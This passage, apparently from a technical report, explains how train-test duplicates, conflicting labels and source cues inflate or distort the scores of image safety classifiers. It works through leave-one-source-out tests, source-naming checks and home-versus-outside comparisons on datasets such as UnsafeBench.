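The formula can also show how many copies it would take to explain a large gap. Suppose a safety classifier is right on 85% of its home test set and 60% of an outside one. If copies caused the whole gap, the clean accuracy at home would also be 60%. Assuming the classifier is right on every copy, 0.85 = (1 − p) × 0.60 + p, where p is the share of copies, so copies would have to make up 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5% of the home test set. If a careful search finds 5%, the clean accuracy at home is at least (0.85 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 84.2%. Those copies then added at most 0.8 points, and nearly all of the gap must have other causes, such as source cues or harder images in the outside test set.

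The formula describes the two groups correctly, but it doesn't show that copying caused the difference in their scores. Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, on ImageNet's validation images. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 images with a match in LAION and 53.5% of the others. The matched images raised its overall accuracy by 0.6 points, to 54.2%. OpenCLIP may have benefited from training on these images, but pictures that appear all over the web may also be easier to recognise. A random sample of the same size scored about the same as the full set, which rules out chance but not the possibility that the matched images were easier.

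Buljić and Muminović found a case where a difference of this kind was mostly misleading. Three harmonisation methods had two to five times lower error on the test images that shared a photograph with the training set. But 99% of those images came from one of the benchmark's four source collections, compared with 44% of the other test images. Within that collection, the error on the shared images was only about 1.5 to 1.6 times lower. When they also matched images by the size of the recoloured object, they no longer detected a difference for any of the three methods, though they note that a small effect could still exist.

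If most of the copied images are blatant pornography and most of the others are borderline violence, a safety classifier will do better on the copied ones even if it has memorised nothing. Evaluators should therefore compare copied and uncopied images within the same source and category of harm, which removes much of this problem.

### Why F1 has to be recomputed from counts

The accuracy formula doesn't work for F1, because F1 isn't an average over images. In terms of counts, it equals

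2 × unsafe images flagged / (2 × unsafe images flagged + safe images flagged + unsafe images missed).

F1 excludes safe images that the classifier correctly passes, so copies can affect it much more than accuracy, especially if most of the copies are unsafe. In the hypothetical test below, 200 of the 1,000 images are unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones have a copy in the training set.

| Test images | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Accuracy | F1 |
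|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 92.0% | 0.80 |
| The 100 copies | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The other 900 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 91.1% | 0.60 |

Removing the copies lowers accuracy by less than one point but lowers F1 from 0.80 to 0.60. Putting the original F1 into the accuracy formula would give (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.78, and wrongly suggest that the copies hardly mattered.

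Part of the fall in F1 comes from the changed mix of images, since only 11% of the remaining images are unsafe, compared with 20% before. The evaluator can separate this effect from changes in the classifier's performance by looking at recall and the false positive rate. Recall falls from 80% to 60%, while the false positive rate stays at 5%. With those rates and the original mix, F1 would be 0.67, so about 13 of the 20 points lost come from lower recall and the rest from the changed mix.

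Larson and Leach saw a similar difference in real data. When they removed copies from the published malware datasets with the most overlap, accuracy fell by up to 8 points and macro-F1 by up to 15. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. If a safety classifier has a separate label for each kind of harm, many copies in a rare category, such as self-harm, could inflate its macro-F1 more than its accuracy.

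### Copies with conflicting labels

Copies lower the score if the training label contradicts the test label. Ramos and colleagues measured this with ResNet50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. Their published figures for near-identical images also include the identical ones, so the near-copy rows below come from subtracting the identical group.

| ImageNet validation images | Number | ResNet50 accuracy |
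|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in training, same label | 11 | 100% |
| Exact copy in training, different label | 778 | 29% |
| Near-copy in training, same label | 801 | 96% |
| Near-copy in training, different label | 90 | 47% |
| No copy found | 48,320 | 81% |
| All | 50,000 | 80% |

Near-copies mostly have matching labels and raise the score slightly. Exact copies mostly have conflicting labels and lower the score, and they make up about nine in ten of the conflicts. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) explains that ImageNet's developers apparently removed copies within each class but not between classes, so the exact copies that remained were those with different labels.

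Memorising the conflicting labels from the training copies explains only some of ResNet50's errors on these images. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the exact copies from the training set and trained a ResNet50 again, accuracy on the affected validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, still far below the model's overall accuracy of 76.0%. Many of the images are difficult for other reasons, such as showing one of two similar dog breeds or several objects that each have their own class.

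Overall accuracy was 76.0% both before and after. The affected images are only 1.6% of the validation set, so a gain of 13 points on them raises overall accuracy by about 0.2 points, which normal variation between training runs can easily hide. Kisel and colleagues instead kept the trained models and removed the affected images from the validation set. Accuracy then rose by about 0.7 points for a version of OpenCLIP and 1 point for a network trained on ImageNet. Most of the increase probably comes from dropping difficult images, since OpenCLIP hadn't been trained on ImageNet's labels and still gained.

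Retraining a classifier without the copied images and testing it on the same test set is the better way to measure how the copies affected its score. Removing the copies from the test set takes much less computation, but it also changes how hard the test is.

Copies of the same image may often have conflicting labels in safety datasets. The annotators of UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, so if two copies of a borderline picture had been labelled separately, one could easily be "safe" and the other "unsafe". A classifier that memorised the training copy's label would then be wrong on the test copy. Evaluators should report results separately for copies with matching and conflicting labels, because memorisation raises the score on the first group and lowers it on the second, which can leave the total almost unchanged.

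### How much copies changed scores on other datasets

The table shows how accuracy changed when researchers removed or replaced the copies, or made a new split without them. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (Laroca, Estevam and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies in the table, examined datasets for reading licence plates. It counted two different photographs of the same plate as near-copies, because a model that has memorised the plate's characters can output them without reading the image.

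| Dataset | Test images with a copy in training | Change in accuracy without the copies | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | falls 0.4 points on average | Barz and Denzler |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.9% | falls 2.7 points on average | Barz and Denzler |
| ImageNet, exact copies | 1.6% | rises 0.7 to 1 point | Kisel and colleagues |
| ImageNet, near-copies | 0.5% | changes by less than 0.1 points | Kisel and colleagues |
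| AOLP licence plates, random split | 46.9% | falls 1.8 to 3.6 points | Laroca and colleagues |
| AOLP licence plates, split by type of scene | 67.6% | falls 1.3 to 3.1 points | Laroca and colleagues |
| CCPD licence plates | 19.1% | falls 1.2 to 5.2 points | Laroca and colleagues |
| MalNet-Tiny malware images | 36.2% | falls 8.4 points | Larson and Leach |

The share of copies in a test set, p, is a poor guide to their effect on the score, because copies add p × (copy accuracy − clean accuracy). In one of the AOLP splits, two-thirds of the test images show a plate that is also in the training set, yet accuracy falls by no more than 3.1 points without this overlap. The models could read at least 95% of the new plates too, so copies could add little. On CIFAR-100 the share is much smaller, but the models were wrong on roughly a fifth to a third of the images without copies, so each copy could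 raise the score more.

A drop of a few points can mean a large relative increase in errors. On AOLP, the models made more than twice as many errors without the copies. The drop of "between 9% and 14%" in Barz and Denzler's abstract is relative to the original performance, while the table gives percentage points.

Copies can also change which model looks best. The top model on one AOLP split came third once the copies were removed. On CIFAR-100 the order stayed the same, and on CIFAR-10 only two models swapped places. Copies are a bigger concern when choosing between two safety classifiers that score one point apart than between two that score 15 points apart.

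Some of these comparisons involved training on fewer images, which could lower accuracy by itself. Larson and Leach checked for this by adding more copies of existing images to a training set. The larger set didn't produce a more accurate classifier, so they attribute the drop in accuracy to the test images that had copies in training.

Copies probably matter less when the model trained on them without the test's labels. In *Reversible Column Networks*, leaving roughly 1,200 copies in the training data raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which the researchers think is because the copies didn't have their true labels. This may also apply to classifiers built on CLIP, such as Q16, since CLIP may have trained on some of the test images with web captions rather than safety labels. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training images, so an outside evaluator can only search for copies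 in the safety training data.

### What is missing for unsafe images

There appears to be no published independent audit of copies in an unsafe-image dataset, though a search limited to research papers could have missed one. Some dataset papers describe their own precautions. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined memes from four public datasets into one collection of 10,662, removed exact copies and put each verified group of near-copies in the same part of the split. One of the four sources, Harm-C, had already had duplicates removed. *MOMENTA* (2021) describes running two duplicate-removal tools on it, one after the other, and keeping the sharpest version of each meme. These steps should reduce the number of copies, but they don't show how many remain or how much they affect the scores.

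Ramos and colleagues report that OpenAI, CLIP's developer, also searched the model's training data for copies of images from many test sets and found overlap of up to 21.5%. Hateful Memes, another of the four sources that Li and colleagues used, was among the few test sets with no overlap, because it was newer than CLIP's training data.

The figures from CIFAR, licence plates and malware may not apply to safety datasets. Copies could be more common there because people widely repost shocking pictures and memes, but developers who search for many different keywords may collect fewer repeats. Without an audit, an evaluator can use the formula to calculate a plausible range but can't look up a typical value.

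The law makes such audits harder. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and researchers often have no exemption. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of this kind. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024, but an auditor who downloads images using an old copy could still end up with illegal files. Other images are legal to hold but harmful to pass on, such as intimate pictures posted without consent or photographs of identifiable victims.

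Many developers publish only web addresses for these reasons, and some of the addresses stop working. Ramos and colleagues could download only about 2.9 million of the roughly 3.3 million images in one ordinary collection. Unsafe images probably disappear faster, since websites delete the ones they notice. An outside audit then covers only the images still online, and the copies among them may not be typical of those in the full dataset.

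Developers can publish hashes and embeddings so that others can run some checks without access to the images. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M using embeddings that LAION had released. Those embeddings didn't fully match the ones the researchers computed with CLIP, so they had to resize their own images to compensate. A threshold such as 0.98 is reliable only if both sides prepare the images and compute the embeddings the same way, so developers should also publish their exact procedure.

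Hashes also let anyone who has a picture check whether its hash is in the dataset, and embeddings give a rough idea of what a picture shows. Developers who consider sharing them too risky can run the auditor's search program on their own computers and publish only the results. A useful report would give the number of exact copies and near-copies, how many have conflicting labels, and how many in each group the classifier got right and wrong.

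Even with published hashes, a person still has to decide whether two similar pictures are near-copies. The developers' staff can do this for images they may lawfully hold, and blurred or grey thumbnails are often enough to recognise the same scene. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so developers can remove matches before anyone opens the files. If a reviewer finds a suspected abuse image that isn't on those lists, they should stop and follow the legal reporting procedure, even if this leaves the audit incomplete.

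## Testing whether the classifier relies on marks of the source

Source cues can remain in a dataset after all duplicate images are removed. To check whether they exist, an evaluator can train a separate model to identify each image's source. The evaluator can also retrain the safety classifier without one source and measure how much worse it does on images from that source. To test a suspected cue, such as a logo, the evaluator can alter it and see whether the classifier's answers change.

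### Naming the source

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced source naming in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a classifier on images from 12 widely used datasets, and it identified the dataset of a new image with accuracy well above chance, as Saleknia and Sabokrou recount in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming the dataset an image came from, using three large web collections chosen for their diversity. A neural network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged only 45.4% on the same task, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. An evaluator therefore can't rule out source cues by looking through a dataset.

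Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew three random samples from a single collection and treated them as separate sources. The network could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it was right on only about 33% of new images, which is chance level for three sources. If accuracy in an evaluator's own control is well above chance, something other than source marks is raising the model's accuracy, perhaps copies shared between the training and test images.

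Researchers disagree about what these networks recognise. When Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou point to the image's original size, which leaves a trace that largely survives such changes. Networks usually receive every picture at one fixed size, but resizing leaves slightly different patterns depending on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave their trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in one of the collections, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection.

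They also shrank every picture to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 × 224, which lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. This step removes fine detail as well as resizing traces, so some of the drop may reflect lost content. Original size is clearly a strong cue, but accuracy was still about twice the chance level, so it is probably not the only one.

An evaluator can find out which cues matter by keeping one kind of information in each picture and discarding the rest. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes transforming the pictures and then training a new model to identify their source. For example, turning a picture into a depth map keeps the shape of the scene but removes its texture. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes cutting a 20 × 20 pixel patch from the corner of each picture in a face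 recognition dataset. A network trained on these patches still did far better than chance, even though the patches didn't show the face. The same check would suit a safety dataset, since websites often put their logos in a corner.

### Holding the safety label fixed

If most of the unsafe images come from one source, a model can identify that source by recognising gore or nudity. To prevent this, the evaluator trains one model to identify sources using only safe images and another using only unsafe images. For UnsafeBench, the first model would use 3,228 safe images from LAION-5B and 2,870 from Lexica, and always predicting LAION-5B would be right 53% of the time. The second would use 1,832 unsafe images from LAION-5B and 2,216 from Lexica, and always predicting Lexica would be right 55% of the time.

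Images with the same label can still differ in content between sources, since one source may have more sexual images and the other more violent ones. Comparing images found with the same keyword reduces this difference. The model that predicts the source should also receive the same input as the safety classifier, because a cue missing from that input can't affect the classifier. For a classifier built on CLIP, the input is CLIP embeddings.

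On UnsafeBench, both models would probably succeed easily. Qu and colleagues found that the AI-generated images were noisier and more complex than the real-world ones and had separate embeddings. The models' success would show only that source cues are available. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) makes the same point about object recognition, where accuracy at naming datasets doesn't show how well a model trained on one dataset will work on another.

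A cue can reveal the label without affecting a model's answers. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined MSSBench, which pairs photographs with requests to a chatbot. The chatbot has to judge whether the scene makes the request dangerous, as when someone standing on a railway track asks how to photograph trains. The safe photographs come from COCO, a standard research collection, and the unsafe ones from the web. A rule that labels any image with a side longer than 640 pixels "unsafe" is right in 82.3% of cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than this rule.

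The researchers then placed every photograph on a 1024 × 1024 canvas, which removed the size cue, and retested four open models. They measured AUC, the chance that a random unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a random safe one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUC fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the two best models, so they weren't relying on image size. But the models had probably never trained on MSSBench's labels, and a classifier that did train on them could easily learn the size rule.

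Evaluators can run a quick version of this check on any dataset, even one without source records, by predicting the safety label from file properties such as width, height, format and compression. They should try several kinds of property, because a dataset can pass one check and fail another. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, predicted labels from coarse colour statistics alone. The AUC was only 0.59 on MSSBench, despite its size cue, but 0.99 on VLGuard and 1.00 on MMSafeAware, two other safety benchmarks. Colour can also reflect content, such as blood, so a high score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a source cue.

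### Leaving one source out

In a leave-one-source-out test, the evaluator trains the classifier on every source but one, tests it on the source left out, and repeats this for each source. The evaluator then compares the results with those from ordinary cross-validation on the same data, where every source contributes to both training and testing.

The most detailed study of this kind for a safety classifier concerns text prompts, not images. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to label prompts to language models as malicious or benign. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, including collections of harmful requests, emails with hidden instructions and ordinary questions. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. A logistic regression then predicted the label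 from a weighted sum of these numbers. Some image classifiers work in much the same way, with CLIP embeddings as their input.

In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, it fell 8.4 points to 0.912. This test took 17 rounds because Fomin merged two very similar datasets. The gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

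The results behind the average vary widely between datasets. Six datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare the classifier's accuracy on each with and without that dataset's training data. Without it, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one test set and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different sets of prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the classifier caught only 43% when HarmBench was left out of training.

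Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because among the datasets with both labels, excluding one that is 95% malicious, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training.

The gap may have causes other than source cues. Leaving out a dataset can remove a kind of attack that the others lack, which makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to source cues. The AUC of 0.912 also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. An evaluator should therefore also calculate a separate AUC for each source that has both labels.

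### Fomin's search for shortcuts

Fomin also trained a model to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. Fomin doesn't describe doing this separately for malicious and benign prompts, so the model may have succeeded partly by distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones, or one kind of attack from another.

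To find out which features the safety classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. The features are usually easier to interpret than the activations. Fomin then measured how much of each feature's weight survived when a dataset was left out:

r = min over datasets i of (weight when dataset i is left out / weight with all datasets).

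A feature's coefficient retention is the smallest fraction of its weight that it keeps when the classifier is trained without any one of the datasets. For example, a feature whose weight is 2.0 in the full classifier and falls to 0.4 at its lowest has a retention of 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as dataset shortcuts, which included 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, since 7 features had a retention below 0.3 and 28 had one below 0.7.

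A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. For instance, nearly all the attempts to extract a password came from one dataset, so a feature that detects them could lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out, even if it detects a real attack. When Fomin removed all 14 features, the average AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried similar information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

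Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how much each one changed the overall result on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from smaller datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
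| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (on a different model, Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap, though Fomin didn't try every possible setting. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of malicious emails and lowered it by 34 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The activations that reveal the dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that reveal malicious prompts, so removing the dataset information also damages the classifier's ability to detect malicious prompts.

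### What carries over to images

The leave-one-source-out procedure works for any image classifier that an evaluator can retrain. Each round should be quick for a small network on top of CLIP, but a network like NudeNet or a fine-tuned VLM needs another full training run for every source left out. The test doesn't apply to a VLM that an operator only prompts.

Coefficient retention is harder to apply to image classifiers because it requires a fixed set of features whose weights the evaluator can compare between rounds. Q16 meets this requirement in principle, because choosing the closer of two learned embeddings amounts to taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's CLIP embedding. Those numbers have no clear meaning individually, so interpreting the result would require something like a sparse autoencoder for CLIP. NudeNet learns its features during training, so the features differ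 between rounds and the evaluator can't compare their weights.

The size of Fomin's gap doesn't carry over to images, because an email and a record of a software tool's output look quite different as text, and two image sources may differ less or more. The remedies that failed in that study may also fail on images, but some image cues are easier to remove than any of the cues in that study. For example, a developer can crop out a border before training.

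There appears to be no published leave-one-source-out study of image safety classifiers, though a limited search of research papers could have missed one. The closest result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two VLMs. When they trained on one of two similar benchmarks, MSSBench and VSCBench, and tested on the other, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 when they trained and tested on the same benchmark.

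The top of that second range is too high, because 58.5% of MSSBench's records shared an image with the training data. When the researchers made sure that no image appeared in both the training and test data, the best classifiers reached 0.88 to 0.90, so the gap remains large. The two benchmarks may also define danger differently, which could explain some of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also show why an evaluator should report error rates along with AUC. They set each classifier's threshold to flag about 5% of safe cases on the training benchmark. The same thresholds flagged up to 79.5% of safe cases on the other benchmark. Choosing new thresholds with labelled safe examples from the second benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, but the classifiers then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe cases. A new threshold corrects for a shift in the scores, but it can't help a classifier that ranks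 unsafe images no higher than safe ones.

### A design for unsafe images

An evaluator could start with UnsafeBench, because both of its halves contain safe and unsafe images, found with the same keywords and labelled by the same people.

1. Find copies and near-copies across the whole dataset and keep each group together. In Fomin's data, 10.5% of the prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, so a source may not be fully left out unless the evaluator does this.
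2. Set aside a fifth of each half as a test set. For Lexica, that is about 443 unsafe and 574 safe images.
3. Train one classifier on 1,400 unsafe and 2,200 safe images from LAION-5B only.
4. Train a second classifier on the same numbers of unsafe and safe images, taking half of each from LAION-5B and half from Lexica.
5. Test both classifiers on the Lexica test set and compare recall, false positive rate and AUC.
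6. Swap the two sources and repeat everything with several random draws of the training images.

Both classifiers have the same test images and the same number of training images, so harder images or a smaller training set can't explain the difference. But a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance, because with 443 unsafe images, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

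A large gap would show that a classifier trained on LAION's images carries over poorly to Lexica's, but not why, since the two halves differ in style and subject as well as in source marks. A second test within the LAION half can narrow down the cause. The evaluator uses the images' web addresses to group them by website, then divides the websites into ten sets. The classifier is trained on nine sets and tested on the tenth, with each set left out in turn. Comparing the result with ordinary ten-fold cross-validation shows how much the classifier's score benefits from training and testing on images from the same websites. This works only if enough websites contributed several images each.

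The shared keywords and annotators help isolate the effect of the source, but they also make the test easier than one on a new source. Adding a third source, such as the photographs in SMID, would make the test more realistic. Those photographs would first need new labels under UnsafeBench's definitions, or the gap in scores would also reflect disagreements about what counts as unsafe.

An evaluator with only two or three sources should report the result for each one separately. In Fomin's study, the gap varied so much between datasets that an evaluator using only two of them could have reached almost any conclusion.

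### Sources with only one label

If a left-out source contains only unsafe images, the evaluator can measure recall on it but not the false positive rate, precision or AUC. If the source contains only safe images, the evaluator can measure only the false positive rate. Accuracy is misleading in both cases, because a classifier that flags everything scores 100% on an all-unsafe source and 0% on an all-safe one.

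One partial solution is to leave an unsafe-only source and a safe-only source out of training together, so that an AUC can be calculated on the pair. The classifier then can't have learned either source's logo. It may still benefit from a broader difference, for example if unsafe pictures tend to be amateur snapshots and safe ones professional photographs. The evaluator should try several pairings and see how much the AUC varies.

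Combining such sources into one test set can also hide how the classifier treats each one. Barrios and Barrios merged MOSSBench, another benchmark of images and requests, with SIUO, whose 167 cases are all unsafe. For 13 of their 14 models, the SIUO cases got lower risk scores than the unsafe MOSSBench cases. The merged score would therefore change with the proportion of cases from each source, even if the models stayed the same. The researchers report the two sources separately.

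Leaving out a source is a poor test if that source supplied an entire category of harm. In the video dataset by de Freitas and colleagues, all the pornography came from one website. A classifier trained without that website would have only gore as examples of inappropriate videos, so the test would measure whether a gore detector recognises pornography. The test needs at least two sources for each category of harm.

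Source naming has a similar limit. An evaluator can compare an unsafe-only source with other unsafe images, but can't compare it with a safe-only source while holding the label fixed. The best remedy is to collect images with the missing label from the same source. Even a hundred harmless pictures from a gore forum, used only for testing, would show whether the classifier flags everything from that forum.

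### Changing the mark and keeping the content

A gap in the leave-one-source-out test doesn't show which feature of the source caused it. To find out, the evaluator changes one feature of the test images at a time and compares the classifier's answers before and after. The change must not affect the correct label. Strong blurring can hide a wound and cropping can remove a weapon, so a person should check a sample of the changed images.

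Each change also needs a control, because some classifiers react to almost any alteration. The table gives examples.

| Suspected cue | Change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Logo or watermark | add it to images without it, paint it out where it appears | add an unrelated logo, paint out a patch elsewhere |
| Border | remove it, or add it to other images | add a border of another colour |
| Original size | shrink all images to one small size, then enlarge them | shrink them slightly less |
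| Compression | save all images at the lowest quality found in either source | save each image again at its own quality |
| Style | redraw images in the style of the other source | redraw them in a third style |

Suppose an evaluator adds a forum's logo to 500 harmless pictures and the classifier newly flags 60 of them, while an unrelated logo in the same place causes only 12 new flags. The forum's logo then accounts for about 48 flags, which is roughly 10 percentage points of the false positive rate. If painting out the logo also makes the classifier miss gore that it caught before, there is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the logo as a mark of the source.

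Size and compression are harder to test because the evaluator can't restore detail that an image has already lost. Saving a heavily compressed picture at high quality doesn't remove the earlier damage, so the evaluator has to degrade the better images to match the worse ones. Style is the hardest to test because software that redraws a picture may change its content or leave traces of its own. Qu and colleagues looked at how artistic style and grid layouts affect classifiers. Edited safe–unsafe pairs, such as those in SafeEditBench, don't test the effect of style because they change the content and keep the background.

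Cues that people can't see are also worth testing, especially in classifiers built on CLIP. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that produce embeddings. A simple classifier could tell which of six compression levels an image had from the embeddings of CLIP and similar models, with over 80% accuracy for the best models. The compression level was generally harder to identify from the embeddings of networks trained on images without captions.

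The same researchers tested when these traces affect recognition. They labelled each test image using the labels of the training images with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the training images had one compression level and the test image had another. It fell much more, especially for CLIP-type models, when the training images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression level and those of the right class didn't. Compression therefore reduces accuracy most when it correlates with the label. If a safety classifier's unsafe training images were all heavily compressed, the evaluator has to test that classifier itself and can't rely on evidence that CLIP generally tolerates compression.

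Before trusting a negative result, the evaluator should check that the test can detect a cue. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial marks whose position depended on the image's class, trained several kinds of network on the marked images, and tested them on both marked and clean images. Networks that relied on the marks did much worse on the clean images. Convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, relied on the marks least, and longer training tended to increase the reliance. An evaluator can adapt this method by planting a faint mark on the unsafe training images, retraining the safety classifier and checking whether the test detects the mark.

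Controlled changes can reveal only the cues that researchers think to test. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that a network trained to tell sources apart can switch to another trace when the first is suppressed. If a classifier does much worse on a source left out of training but is unaffected by changes to logos, borders, size and compression, it may depend on an untested cue, or the source may contain unfamiliar kinds of images.

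## Comparing scores on home and outside test sets

Testing for individual source cues requires access to the classifier and often to its training data. Comparing the classifier's scores on home and outside test sets requires only published results, and it also picks up the effect of cues that nobody thought to test. But some test sets are easier than others, so a drop may only mean that the outside set is harder, and a steady score on an easier set may hide a real loss. An evaluator can allow for this with a reference model that didn't train on the home dataset.

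### Allowing for an easier test set

The evaluator works out how far the trained classifier leads the reference model on each test set and subtracts the outside lead from the home lead:

home advantage = (trained − reference, at home) − (trained − reference, outside).

Suppose a trained classifier scores 90% on the home test set and 80% on the outside set, while the reference scores 75% and 65%. Both fall by 10 points because the outside set is harder. The classifier leads by 15 points on each set, so its home advantage is zero. If the reference had scored 80% on the outside set, the classifier would have had no lead there, and its home advantage would be 15 points.

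The calculation assumes that training would produce the same lead on both sets if the home images offered no special benefit. A positive result doesn't prove leakage, because the home training and test images also share a policy, a set of categories and a team of annotators. The best reference is the same model before its safety training, run with the same prompt, because a different model may happen to be strong on one of the test sets.

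### Three classifiers trained on UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues trained three classifiers, the PerspectiveVision models, on UnsafeBench. The first is called a "linear probe" but is actually a set of small multi-layer networks on top of CLIP, one for each of the 11 categories of harm. The second uses prompt learning, the method behind Q16. The third is LLaVA, an open VLM, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. GPT-4V, which they prompted but did not train, can serve as the reference.

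They tested all four models on five outside sets. One is SMID, and another has 1,800 pornographic photographs and drawings from NudeNet's training data. A self-harm set has 544 images of hanging and 50 of scars, and a violent behaviour set has 132 images, many of them showing weapons. The MultiHeaded set has 800 AI-generated images and is named after a classifier trained on it. The table gives F1 scores from the published version of the paper. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

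| Test set | Linear probe | Prompt learning | Fine-tuned LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench (home) | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| SMID | 0.365 | 0.619 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| NudeNet's data | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.800 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.654 | 0.508 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| Mean of the five outside sets | 0.708 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.789 |
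| Home advantage over GPT-4V | 0.223 | −0.045 | 0.101 | |

On the home test set, the linear probe scores 0.859 and GPT-4V scores 0.717, a lead of 0.142 for the probe. On SMID, the probe trails GPT-4V by 0.167, so its home advantage relative to SMID is 0.142 + 0.167 = 0.309. Its average home advantage over the five sets is 0.223.

LLaVA loses most of its 0.127 F1 lead over GPT-4V when both are tested on outside sets. LLaVA's F1 falls by only 0.03 from home to the outside average, but GPT-4V's rises by 0.07. The outside sets were apparently easier, so LLaVA's small drop is not good evidence that it generalizes well.

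Prompt learning has no home advantage, and it never outscored GPT-4V on home test sets. One possible reason is that it adjusts far fewer parameters than the linear probe, which has roughly three million for about 8,100 training images.

The home advantage is smallest against the MultiHeaded set for both the probe (0.065) and LLaVA (0.029). That set is also the most similar to UnsafeBench. Its images are AI-generated, like half of UnsafeBench's, and it comes from an earlier project by mostly the same researchers, who may have labelled images in a similar way. This similarity is only a tentative explanation for the smaller advantage, because prompt learning doesn't follow the same pattern.

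### Averages that don't match their columns

Readers who use the averages printed in the preprint by Qu and colleagues will get slightly different answers, because only one of the four outside averages matches the plain mean of its column in that version. The printed averages are 0.752 for the probe (plain mean 0.703), 0.802 for prompt learning (0.802), 0.836 for LLaVA (0.815) and 0.830 for GPT-4V (0.789).

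The published version calls its overall score an "aggregated" F1, which may mean that the researchers pooled all the images before calculating it. A pooled F1 is a mean of the separate F1 scores, with each set weighted by its number of unsafe images plus its number of flagged images. NudeNet's 1,800 unsafe images would then count far more than the 132 images of violent behaviour. All the models do well on the NudeNet images, so pooling would raise the average.

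Pooling can't explain every discrepancy, though. For the linear probe, the published table gives 0.771 both for all six test sets and for the five outside ones. The six-set figure should be higher, because it includes a home set with a score of 0.859. A combination of Q16 and NudeNet has a printed outside score of 0.530, which can't be an average of its scores on the four sets that neither classifier trained on, because those range from 0.585 to 0.977.

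The main result holds despite these problems. With the published outside averages, the home advantage is 0.201 for the probe, −0.002 for prompt learning and 0.117 for LLaVA. An evaluator should still start from the individual columns and show the calculation.

### Ceilings, unsafe-only sets and the choice of reference

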